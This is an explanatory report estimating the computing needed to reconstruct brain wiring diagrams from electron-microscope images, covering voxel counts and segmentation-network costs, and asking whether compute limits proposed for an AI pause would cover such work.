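# How much computing it takes to reconstruct a brain's wiring, and whether limits on AI training would cover it

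## How brain tissue becomes a wiring diagram, and what limits on AI computing count

A connectome is a map of the neurons in nervous tissue and of the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, and they have reconstructed small pieces of mouse and human brain. For the fly, mouse and human tissue, they rely on artificial neural networks to trace each cell through thousands of microscope images. Those networks run on the same kind of chips as other AI systems. Several governments now regulate AI by the amount of computing it uses, and some groups want far tighter limits as part of a pause on advanced AI. Whether such limits would cover brain mapping depends on how much computing the mapping takes and on what the limits measure.

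### From tissue to wiring diagram

The work starts with dead tissue. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually in an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope resolves nothing much smaller than 200 nanometres, as Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, explains. The finest branches of a fly neuron are thinner than that, and the gap at a synapse is only about 10 nanometres wide. (A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can cope.)

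One well-documented mammalian case is the MICrONS project, which reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine cut the block into 27,972 sections, each nominally 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several sections in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. When the images are stacked, each pixel becomes a voxel, which here represents a block of tissue about 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres.

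Alignment, the next stage, is the first to use neural networks. Each section is imaged as overlapping tiles, and the part of the MICrONS volume that the team processed contains about 95 million of them. Conventional software stitched the tiles together and roughly stacked the sections. But thin sections stretch, crack and fold, so a nerve fibre in one image rarely lines up exactly with its continuation in the next. To correct this, the team used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, to estimate how far each pixel had shifted between neighbouring sections. The team also saved the aligned volume at a resolution of 8 nanometres instead of 4 to keep the data manageable. Halving the resolution in both directions of the image plane leaves a quarter as many voxels, so every later stage that works voxel by voxel needs proportionately less computing.

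Segmentation then assigns every voxel to the neuron or other cell it belongs to. MICrONS used an affinity network, which predicts in one pass over the image whether adjacent voxels belong to the same cell. The main alternative, a flood-filling network, traces one neuron at a time by growing outward from a seed point.

Segmentation first produces small fragments, and a further step, agglomeration, joins them into larger pieces. *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition*, a study of a smaller block of mouse visual cortex, describes the same sequence from small fragments to cells. In MICrONS, software merged two fragments when the network's predictions, averaged over the boundary between them, were high enough, a rule called mean affinity. This form of agglomeration is arithmetic on numbers the network has already produced.

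A connectome also needs the synapses. In MICrONS, software detected 524 million of them and matched each to the cells it connects. Bae and colleagues checked the result against 8,611 synapses marked by hand. An estimated 96% of the detections were real, and the software had found 89% of the real synapses. A separate network identified cell nuclei. In the fly study *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025) used convolutional networks to segment cells, nuclei and mitochondria, to locate synapses, and to predict which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. Labeling each additional feature can require another network, and more computing, on the same images.

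The software's output still contains mistakes. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error fuses separate neurons into one. In the mouse volume, the software had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. Humans have done most of the proofreading, which means finding and repairing these errors. By September 2024, the larger part of the MICrONS volume had received 1,046,656 edits, but only 1,433 of its about 84,000 individually segmented neurons had proofread axons (the long output fibres). A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, and Bae and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 edits per axon, so one axon can take from a day to more than two weeks.

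Fly neurons take much less time to proofread than mouse neurons. Bates and colleagues needed 155 proofreaders and about 30 work-years for roughly 160,000 fly neurons. At 2,000 hours per work-year, that is a little over 20 minutes per neuron. Schons gives a similar figure of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

Computing is now replacing some of this labour. Automated error correction has already made more than 164,000 of the MICrONS edits. Google Research's PATHFINDER includes a network, trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, that scores whether two fragments would look like a real cell if joined. Schons credits PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80. A future whole-brain project may therefore need far fewer people and somewhat more chips than the finished projects did.

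### Counting operations

The usual unit for AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most non-integer values. Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP because chip specifications usually do the same. Some software counts it as one, so mixing the conventions produces an error of a factor of two, which is tolerable in an estimate of this sort.

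FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write the speed as "FLOPS". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international pause mechanism, uses the total for the computation that goes into training a model and the speed for the capability of a cluster of chips.

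Converting from one to the other takes four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues list this method as one of two standard ways to estimate training compute, and it works equally well for running a trained network. Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format, because chips generally process short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs spread over many chips.

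Take 100 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and run them for one day (86,400 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Ten chips would reach the same total in ten days. The 40% figure comes from the training of large models, and a network processing petabytes of images may fall below it if storage cannot deliver the images fast enough.

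The other method is to count the operations inside the network, which differ between training and inference. Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. For each example, the network first computes an answer (the forward pass), and then a backward pass works out how every parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so Sevilla and colleagues multiply the forward count by three. Inference, which is using the finished network on new data, needs only the forward pass.

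Suppose one forward pass over a block of image costs *f* FLOP. If the network processes *T* blocks during training, counting repeats, and afterwards runs over *V* blocks of brain, then

training compute = 3 × *f* × *T*

inference compute = *f* × *V*

and the ratio of training to inference is 3*T*/*V*. The cost of the network itself cancels out. With a million blocks in training and a billion in the brain, training comes to 0.3% of the inference compute. Twice as much tissue doubles the inference and leaves the training where it was, at least as long as the same network still works on the new tissue. The numbers in this example are invented, but the asymmetry is real, and much of what follows turns on it.

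### What a limit on AI computing can measure

Most existing rules set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, and impose legal duties on developers whose models took more than that to train. Proposals for a pause would forbid training above some threshold. The reasoning is that training compute roughly tracks what a model will be able to do, and that a regulator can measure it early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends the measure as a pragmatic, though indirect, proxy for risk.

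*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that they all attach their obligations to training, not inference. It treats this as a gap because a developer can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model reason for longer or try many times. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24. The argument concerns general-purpose models, but brain-mapping projects do most of their computing as inference, so a plain cap on inference FLOP would regulate them too, even if lawmakers didn't intend it.

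A limit can also apply to hardware, by capping the number of advanced chips that one site may hold or link together without registration or permission. Large collections of chips are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can pick out, whereas 100 fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A chip limit applies whatever the chips compute, so without an exemption it would cover a laboratory tracing neurons just as it would a company training a chatbot. The laboratory would not necessarily have to stop, though. In the regime that the paper describes, inspectors and monitoring equipment verify what the chips are doing, and permitted work continues.

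The remaining option is to limit speed, the FLOP/s at which an operator may run a model. A project can still finish a large job under a speed limit by running it for longer. For example, a job of 10^24 FLOP takes about four months at an achieved speed of 10^17 FLOP/s, and a little over three years at 10^16 FLOP/s. Running for longer often works under a cap on chips too, but it doesn't help with a cap on total operations.

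Proposed limits differ in severity as well as in what they measure. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the thresholds in current proposals into strict ones, above which an activity is prohibited, and regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or comes under monitoring. A brain-mapping project could stay well below the strict threshold but still exceed the regulated one and have to register.

### Why the question arises

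People who worry about AI are interested in connectomes because of whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. According to the report, emulation requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building and running the model. The connectome is part of the structural mapping, and Schons considers emulation impossible without a connectome.

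Some advocates of a halt to advanced AI want researchers to work on brain emulation in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has sought an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human systems since 2023. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports a proposal by Nate Soares that researchers pursue whole-brain emulation or human cognitive enhancement instead of building general AI from scratch. One reason is that regulators may find it very hard to tell when work on general AI is safe to resume, while emulation, on this view, carries far lower risks and has clearer criteria for success. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky would then leave the enhanced humans to solve the problem of aligning AI.

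The timeline makes a pause in AI development close to essential for this plan. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with a stated margin of error of another 20 to 50 years. Much of the work is physical handling of tissue, which better software can only partly speed up. Without a pause, emulations will probably arrive after AI systems that do the same intellectual work at far lower cost, and it is hard to see what emulations would add during the dangerous period. The case for funding them is strongest if a moratorium holds for long enough.

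But such a moratorium would restrict AI computing, and mapping a mammalian brain takes a lot of it. A carelessly written limit could obstruct the research that some supporters want the pause to allow time for. The risk depends on how much computing the mapping needs and how much the limit allows.

The estimate starts with the number of voxels, which depends on the volume of tissue and the resolution of the images. Multiplying that number by the operations a segmentation network performs on each voxel gives the inference compute. Training compute is estimated separately because it depends on the labelled examples and hardly at all on the size of the brain. These estimates are then checked against the hardware and running times of the finished fly, mouse and human-tissue projects. Compute for alignment, synapse detection and automated proofreading is added, and the totals are scaled up to whole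 mouse and human brains. Finally, the totals are compared with the limits in current laws and the caps that advocates of a pause have proposed.

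## Counting the voxels to be processed

The number of voxels is the volume of the tissue divided by the volume of one voxel:

voxels = tissue volume / (x × y × z)

Here x and y are the sides of a pixel in the plane of the section, and z is the thickness of the section. A cubic millimetre is 10^18 cubic nanometres. A voxel of 4 × 4 × 40 nm occupies 640 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre of cortex holds 10^18 / 640 ≈ 1.6 × 10^15 voxels, or 1.6 petavoxels. (Tera means 10^12, peta 10^15, exa 10^18 and zetta 10^21. The same prefixes go with bytes, which is one reason people mix the two up.)

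*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives brain volumes of 0.0175 cubic millimetres for a fruit fly, about 500 for a mouse and about 1,200,000 (1,200 cubic centimetres) for a human. Human brains range from roughly 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, but this affects the voxel count much less than the choice of voxel size does. The table applies the formula at four voxel sizes, with the storage in brackets at two bytes per voxel. Many electron-microscope images need only one byte per voxel, which halves the storage.

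| Tissue | Volume (mm³) | 4 × 4 × 40 nm | 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 10 nm cubes | 20 nm cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 0.0175 | 2.7 × 10^13 (55 terabytes) | 6.8 × 10^12 (14 terabytes) | 1.8 × 10^13 (35 terabytes) | 2.2 × 10^12 (4.4 terabytes) |
| Cubic millimetre of cortex | 1 | 1.6 × 10^15 (3.1 petabytes) | 3.9 × 10^14 (780 terabytes) | 1.0 × 10^15 (2 petabytes) | 1.3 × 10^14 (250 terabytes) |
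| Mouse brain | 500 | 7.8 × 10^17 (1.6 exabytes) | 2.0 × 10^17 (390 petabytes) | 5.0 × 10^17 (1 exabyte) | 6.3 × 10^16 (125 petabytes) |
| Human brain | 1,200,000 | 1.9 × 10^21 (3.8 zettabytes) | 4.7 × 10^20 (940 exabytes) | 1.2 × 10^21 (2.4 zettabytes) | 1.5 × 10^20 (300 exabytes) |

The published fly datasets hold about 26 to 50 teravoxels, a range that includes the 27 teravoxels in the table. The datasets differ in voxel size and in how much of the nervous system they cover.

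### How resolution changes the count

Doubling the side of a cubic voxel divides the number of voxels by eight. A human brain has 1.2 × 10^21 voxels at 10 nm, 1.5 × 10^20 at 20 nm and 7.7 × 10^19 at 25 nm. At two bytes a voxel, storage falls below one zettabyte when the voxel side reaches about 13 nm, and is around 150 exabytes at 25 nm. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a map of the Earth's whole surface with one pixel per square millimetre would have 5.1 × 10^20 pixels. A human brain divided into 8 × 8 × 40 nm voxels has nearly the same number of voxels.

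Published estimates of the data needed for the same brain can differ widely because they assume different voxel sizes and bytes per voxel. In *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary arguing for a mouse connectome, Abbott, Bock and colleagues expected roughly a million terabytes, or one exabyte. Collins and colleagues arrive at 85.7 petabytes, about a twelfth as much, assuming 18 nm cubes and one byte per voxel. Using 10 nm cubes and two bytes per voxel gives the exabyte. The larger voxels account for a factor of 5.8 and the single byte for a factor of two.

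The largest usable voxel size depends on the thinnest structures the software has to follow. Zanichelli and colleagues put the thinnest axons at around 50 nm and report that researchers usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nm. Going from 20 nm to 10 nm multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Collins and colleagues take 18 nm as the limit for cubic voxels and 13 × 13 × 46 nm for non-cubic ones, since several groups have traced neurons at similar sizes. They treat these limits as best cases, because tracing also depends on noise, contrast, even staining and the algorithm. A whole-brain project that had to trace axons over centimetres might well need somewhat smaller voxels.

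A common mistake is to assume that voxels are cubes. In connectomics papers, a resolution of "8 nm" is often only the pixel size within each section, while the third dimension is the thickness of the section cut by the knife, 30 to 40 nm. A voxel of 8 × 8 × 40 nm has the same volume as a cube 13.7 nm on a side. Treating it as an 8 nm cube gives five times too many voxels, and the same mistake with 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxels gives ten times too many. Some datasets do have cubic voxels, such as the one in *A connectome of a learning and memory center*, a study of part of the fly brain, where an ion beam milled away tissue between images in steps fine enough to give 8 × 8 × 8 nm voxels. Counting voxels therefore requires checking the section thickness for each dataset.

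### Voxels recorded and voxels processed

The choice that most affects the amount of computing is the resolution at which the networks run. For both large cortex datasets, that resolution was coarser than the microscope's.

In the MICrONS mouse dataset, a typical section image covered 1.2 × 0.82 mm at 4 nm per pixel, or about 6.2 × 10^10 pixels. The microscopes imaged 26,652 sections, so the full stack comes to about 1.6 petavoxels. (The raw data, at 2 petabytes, is larger, partly because neighbouring tiles overlap.) The team then left out the first part of the block, where several consecutive sections had been lost, and kept a run of almost 20,000. It also produced the aligned volume at 8 nm per pixel. According to Bae and colleagues, both the affinity network and the network that finds synapses ran on 8 × 8 × 40 nm voxels. That leaves about 310 teravoxels to process, less than a fifth of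 the full stack.

Networks with easier tasks can use even coarser images. The network that detects cell nuclei, which are thousands of nanometres across, ran at 64 × 64 × 40 nm, so it had one sixty-fourth as many voxels to process per unit of tissue as the segmentation network.

The human dataset, called H01, comes from a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, describes 5,019 sections with an average thickness of 33.9 nm, imaged with 4 × 4 nm pixels. It gives the volume as 1.05 cubic millimetres and the dataset's size as about 1.4 petabytes. Dividing the volume by the voxel size gives 1.9 petavoxels, which seems too many for 1.4 petabytes, probably because cutting squeezes the sections and the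 stated volume is corrected for this while the images are not. The paper describes one section with an area of about 4.5 square millimetres. If it is typical, 5,019 such sections hold 1.4 × 10^15 pixels, which matches the reported size at one byte each.

The networks processed the images at less than full resolution. *Denoising-based Image Compression for Connectomics*, by Minnen, Januszewski and colleagues, used a sample of the H01 images and states that 8 × 8 × 30 nm was the highest resolution used for automated processing. Halving the resolution in both directions within the section leaves a quarter of the 1.4 petavoxels, or 350 teravoxels. The flood-filling network also worked at coarser resolutions, but these add little, because each further halving within the section leaves a quarter as many voxels. All the coarser copies together hold at most a third as many voxels as the finest one.

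Two teams using different microscopes and different kinds of segmentation network each produced 300 to 350 teravoxels for about a cubic millimetre, close to the 390 in the table. A voxel size of 8 × 8 × 40 nm is therefore a reasonable basis for larger brains, and it gives 2 × 10^17 voxels for a mouse and 4.7 × 10^20 for a human. Cubes of 18 nm would lower both figures by a factor of 2.3, and cubes of 10 nm would raise them by a factor of 2.6. The number of operations has to be worked out separately, because a network may process the same voxel several times and a pipeline may run several networks over it.

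A project can still have good reasons to record more than its networks process. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early whole-brain projects to need images sharp enough to show synaptic vesicles and other structures inside cells, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation requires. This is a reason for finer imaging and more storage, but it does not change the resolution needed to trace the neurons.

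### Bytes and compression

A dataset's size in bytes can be far above or below its voxel count. MICrONS has 2 petabytes of raw data, which at one byte per voxel would be 2 petavoxels, over six times the number that the segmentation network processed. The finished files, however, have fewer bytes than voxels. MICrONS Explorer's *Static Repositories*, the download page for the finished data, lists the aligned images at 117 and 55 terabytes for the two parts of the volume. These 172 terabytes hold the roughly 310 teravoxels at 8 × 8 × 40 nm and a series of coarser copies, so the files take up little more than half a byte per voxel. The segmentation of the larger part, which labels each of some 200 teravoxels with the cell it belongs to, takes up only 12 terabytes, or about half a bit per voxel. It compresses so well because neighbouring voxels nearly always have the same label.

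Image compression can go much further than this. Noise compresses badly, so Minnen and colleagues removed it first. They scanned the same tissue quickly and slowly, trained a network to turn the noisy fast scans into clean slow ones, and then applied ordinary image formats such as JPEG XL. This shrank the files 17-fold, and flood-filling networks segmented the compressed images with negligible loss of accuracy. The 17-fold reduction is relative to the 8 × 8 × 30 nm images. Relative to the original 4 nm pixels, the reduction is 68-fold, including a factor of four from downsampling. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a newer method that reaches 128-fold without compromising the reconstruction.

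Collins and colleagues estimate that storing the raw images would cost about $940,000 for a mouse brain and $2.3 billion for a human one, assuming 18 nm voxels and the 2023 disk price of $11 per terabyte. Seventeen-fold compression would cut the human figure to about $130 million. The 128-fold method would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to 19 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes for a human connectome, depending on compression, but no compression method described here comes near the lower end. To reach it, a project would probably have to discard the images and keep only the traced neurons and their connections.

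Compression, even 17-fold, doesn't reduce the number of voxels that a segmentation network has to process, because the software unpacks the images to full size before the network reads them. Compression also adds some computing. Minnen and colleagues estimate that a denoising network of this kind handles tens of millions of pixels per second on one graphics processor. At 30 million per second, one processor would take about a year and a half to process the 1.4 petavoxels of H01. A network trained to segment the compressed data directly could have less to process, but the published tests all segment ordinary images.

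### Images from expansion microscopy

In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues used expansion microscopy on slices of mouse brain, with gels that swell about 16-fold in each direction. They imaged just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of cortex in 6.5 hours.

The formula still holds as long as both volumes refer to the same state of the tissue. The microscope's voxels measured about 150 × 150 × 400 nm in the swollen gel, which corresponds to 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nm in the original brain. Swelling increased the tissue's volume about 3,700-fold, so dividing the swollen volume by the voxel's volume in the original brain would overstate the count by the same factor.

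At the tissue's original scale, one of these voxels occupies about 2,440 cubic nanometres, compared with 2,560 for an 8 × 8 × 40 nm voxel. A mouse brain imaged this way would have about 2 × 10^17 voxels, the same as an electron microscope dataset at the resolution used for processing. Tavakoli and colleagues also used flood-filling networks to segment their images, so the method does not obviously reduce the computing needed for tracing. Their cortex images contained 0.47 teravoxels, including the overlap between tiles. The fly volume with 8 nm cubic voxels has about the same number but covers only a quarter as much tissue.

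Expansion does change the number of colour channels. A light microscope can record particular molecules, such as the proteins that mark a synapse, in separate images of the same tissue. Each channel adds a value per voxel, so storage grows in proportion to the number of channels. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain at 10 nm within a year would produce about 600 terabits per second in greyscale and 18 petabits per second in 30 colours. The number of positions to segment stays the same, though a network that takes several channels as input does somewhat more arithmetic at each position. Some channels may be unnecessary. Tavakoli and colleagues trained networks to predict where certain synaptic proteins lie from the structural image alone, which saves staining and storage but requires running another network.

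Labelling neurons with colours could eventually lower the voxel count too. In barcoding, each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match pieces of a cell by colour even where it can't follow the thin branch between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system with 18 such proteins, made by the research organisation E11 Bio, that improved automatic tracing accuracy eightfold over a single colour. If barcodes made 25 nm cubes good enough for tracing, a brain would have about a sixth as many voxels as at 8 × 8 × 40 nm, but storing 18 channels per voxel would still triple the uncompressed data. This saving in voxels remains hypothetical because no one can yet deliver barcodes to nearly all the neurons of a mammalian brain.

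## Estimating the operations per voxel for the two main segmentation methods

The number of operations a segmentation network performs per voxel is the number for one layer, multiplied by the number of layers and by the number of times the network passes over each voxel. Flood-filling and affinity networks use similar layers. Flood-filling networks need more operations mostly because they pass over each voxel dozens of times, while affinity networks do so only once or twice.

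### How a flood-filling network traces a neuron

*Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and tested it on brain tissue from a zebra finch, a songbird. The software first chooses seeds by running a simple edge filter over the image and picking the points farthest from anything that resembles a membrane, so each seed probably lies well inside a cell.

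The network then processes a window of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels centred on the seed. Its inputs are the image and a mask, which holds the current probability that each voxel belongs to the neuron being traced. At the start, only the seed is marked as part of the neuron. The network outputs an updated mask for the whole window, and the software copies it onto a canvas that covers the entire volume.

To decide where to move the window next, the software checks six planes around the window's centre, 8 voxels away in x and y and 4 voxels away in z. If the most probable voxel on a plane has a probability of at least 0.9, the software adds that voxel to a queue of places to visit. It then moves the window to the next place in the queue, reads the part of the mask already on the canvas, and extends it. To stop the window circling, the software records visited places on a coarse grid with cells of 8 ×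 8 × 4 voxels. When the queue is empty, all voxels above 0.9 become one segment, and the process starts again from another seed.

Since the mask is also an input, the network can correct an earlier prediction when the window reaches a position with more context, but it can't raise a voxel's probability again once it has dropped below 0.5. The method therefore tends to split a neuron rather than fuse two, which is a sensible bias if false merges take longer to repair. On a test block of 520 × 520 × 256 voxels, the flood-filling network got 98.5% of the hand-traced connections right and merged none. The best conventional pipeline in the same test got 96.3% right and had merge errors on 1.7%.

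### The cost of a flood-filling network

In a convolution layer with 3 × 3 × 3 filters, each output value depends on 27 neighbouring positions. A layer stores several numbers, or channels, for each voxel, and every output channel draws on every input channel. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives

FLOP per voxel per layer = 27 × input channels × output channels × 2

With 32 channels in and 32 out, this is 27 × 32 × 32 × 2 = 55,296 FLOP.

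Januszewski and colleagues needed at least 17 such layers. Each layer carries information only one voxel further, so a shallow network can't bring the edges of the window to bear on its centre. Shallower networks did worse, and deeper ones did no better. The layers come in pairs, so 18 is a reasonable number to use, and one pass then costs 18 × 55,296 ≈ 10^6 FLOP per voxel. (The first layer has only two input channels and costs far less than the others. Ignoring this overstates the total by about 5%.)

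The windows overlap heavily. Each one contains 33 × 33 × 17 = 18,513 voxels, but there is roughly one window for every 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 voxels of tissue. An average voxel therefore lies inside 18,513 / 256 ≈ 72 windows, and the cost comes to

10^6 × 72 ≈ 7 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel

The 2016 paper reports that segmenting the test block took 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The block has 69 million voxels, so this is 6.6 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel, which agrees with the estimate above and supports its assumption of 32 channels. The operation count grows with the square of the number of channels, so assuming 16 channels would have given about a quarter of the reported total, and assuming 64 about four times as much.

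The network traces one cell at a time, and Januszewski and colleagues point out that the cost rises with the number of cells in a window, typically two or three in their tissue. The 72 visits already include most of this increase, because the window moves only to points inside the cell it is tracing. The windows for neighbouring cells therefore have different centres, and together they average about one per 256 voxels. Multiplying by two or three again would count most of the increase twice and give about 1.8 × 10^8 FLOP per voxel, well above the reported cost.

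The public *Flood-Filling Networks* code includes an example with a window of 33 × 33 × 33 voxels, steps of 8 voxels in every direction and a depth setting of 12. The window and steps are both larger than in the 2016 paper, and the number of visits per voxel hardly changes, at 35,937 / 512 ≈ 70. If the depth setting counts single layers, segmentation takes 4.7 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel. If it counts pairs of layers, which seems more likely given the paper's design, segmentation takes 9.3 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel.

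In the same example, segmenting a cube 250 voxels on a side takes about seven minutes on an Nvidia P100, an older chip with a peak of about 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. The chip could perform 2.7 × 10^8 FLOP per voxel in that time at full speed. The two possible operation counts would mean it ran at 17% or 35% of its peak, and both are believable.

### How an affinity network segments a volume

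An affinity network outputs three numbers for each voxel, one for each link to a neighbour in x, y and z. These numbers can separate two cells even when no voxel contains the membrane between them, which can happen when sections are thick and the membrane falls between one section and the next. Labelling each voxel as membrane or cell interior would leave those cells joined.

*A Deep Structured Learning Approach Towards Automating Connectome Reconstruction* (Funke, Tschopp and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that later work built on. It uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in several steps and then enlarges it again. The coarse levels provide context with little computation, and copies of the earlier fine levels restore the detail.

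One wrong affinity can fuse two neurons while barely changing the average error, so Funke and colleagues trained the network with an error measure called MALIS. For any two voxels, MALIS finds the path between them whose lowest affinity is as high as possible. That lowest affinity determines whether the two voxels end up in the same segment, so training concentrates on it. Computing MALIS adds operations to training but not to running the network.

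Next, the watershed step turns the affinities into fragments. The software averages the affinities at each voxel to get a map of boundaries, picks the points farthest from any boundary, and grows a region from each until the regions meet. It is designed to produce too many fragments, because later steps can join fragments but can't split them.

Agglomeration treats the fragments as a graph, with a scored link between every pair that touch. The software merges the pair with the best score, updates the scores around it, and repeats until no remaining link passes a chosen threshold. A naive version could take time proportional to the square of the number of links, which would be far too slow for a large volume. Funke and colleagues sorted the scores into 256 bins, which makes the time proportional to the volume, and saw no loss of accuracy. Their whole method, from prediction to agglomeration,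 took about 2.6 seconds per million voxels.

### The cost of an affinity network

The formula for a single layer still applies, but most levels of a U-Net work on a shrunken image. Take a network with four levels, in which each level halves the resolution in all three directions and doubles the number of channels. Each level has two layers on the way down and, except at the bottom, two on the way up. The first layer on the way up has twice the usual number of input channels, because it also receives the copy from the way down. At full resolution with 32 channels, this gives

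27 × 2 × (1 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 32) ≈ 223,000 FLOP per voxel

The lower levels follow in the same way, divided by the shrinkage of the image:

| Level | Positions per original voxel | Channels | FLOP per original voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 223,000 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 64 | 124,000 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 128 | 62,000 |
| 4 | 1/512 | 256 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | 420,000 |

The channel numbers are illustrative, and real designs vary.

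An affinity network also processes some voxels more than once. It has to process a large image in patches, and its predictions are poor at a patch's edge, where it lacks context. *Chunkflow* (Wu, Silversmith et al., 2019) describes software that overlaps neighbouring patches and blends the results, giving most weight to the centre of each patch. If each patch shares between a tenth and a quarter of its width with the next in every direction, the number of operations rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The total is then between 6 × 10^5 and 10^6 FLOP per voxel. A value of 7 × 10^5 falls within this range and is a hundredth of the total for flood-filling.

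One pass of the flood-filling network takes only about 2.4 times as many operations as one pass of this U-Net. The remaining factor of about 40 comes from the overlapping windows. *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019), a review, also attributes flood-filling's heavy computation to this overlap.

The affinity network in the 2016 flood-filling paper required more computation. It used 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP on the test block, or 2 × 10^6 per voxel, and flood-filling used about 33 times as much. The affinity network was not a U-Net and had a context of 35 × 35 × 9 voxels.

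Measured speeds suggest that the saving in chip time is smaller than the saving in operations. Wu and colleagues ran a U-Net on mouse cortex at 880,000 voxels per second on an Nvidia T4, a chip with a peak of about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The flood-filling example manages about 37,000 voxels per second on a P100 with a slightly higher peak. That is a ratio of 24, although the two programs differ in purpose and in how well their developers optimised them. At 7 × 10^5 FLOP per voxel, the T4 would have been running at about 8% of its peak. A network that does little arithmetic per voxel may spend much of its time waiting for data. (The T4's speed also sets an upper limit: that U-Net can't have cost more than about 9 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel.)

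### Shape descriptors as an extra lesson

For several years, flood-filling took more computation than affinity networks but was more accurate. Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, tried to close the accuracy gap by also training the affinity network on a second task. A network trained only to find boundaries can do well by checking a few voxels around each point for a dark membrane. This fails where the membrane is faint. Such places are too rare to affect training much, but a large volume contains enough of them to cause many errors.

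The second task is to predict the local shape of the cell around each voxel. The training software centres a small ball on the voxel and keeps only the part of the ball that lies inside the same cell. It then calculates ten numbers:

- the size of that part (one number)
- the offset from the voxel to the part's centre of mass (three numbers, for x, y and z)
- the spread of the part along each axis, and how the spreads on each pair of axes vary together (six numbers, which describe how elongated the cell is here and which way it runs).

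These are the local shape descriptors. To predict them, the network must use information from the whole surrounding region, not just a few central voxels. In the simplest design, one network predicts both descriptors and affinities, using the same layers for both except the last. If that last layer has 32 input channels and processes each voxel separately, ten more outputs add 32 × 10 × 2 = 640 FLOP per voxel, about a thousandth of the total.

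The more accurate designs chain two networks, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. The first network predicts the descriptors, and the second turns them into affinities, sometimes with the original image as a second input. Sheridan and colleagues tested whether adding a second network was enough to explain the improvement by feeding it affinities instead of descriptors. This worked hardly better than a single network, and they suspect that the second network simply copied its input.

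### Accuracy and cost compared

The comparison covered seven methods. Three were affinity networks without descriptors: a plain one, one that also predicted affinities to more distant voxels, and one trained with MALIS. Three used descriptors, one in a single network and the other two in the chained designs. The seventh was a flood-filling network. The tissue came from one zebra finch dataset and two fly datasets. Within each dataset, the affinity networks all had the same training procedure.

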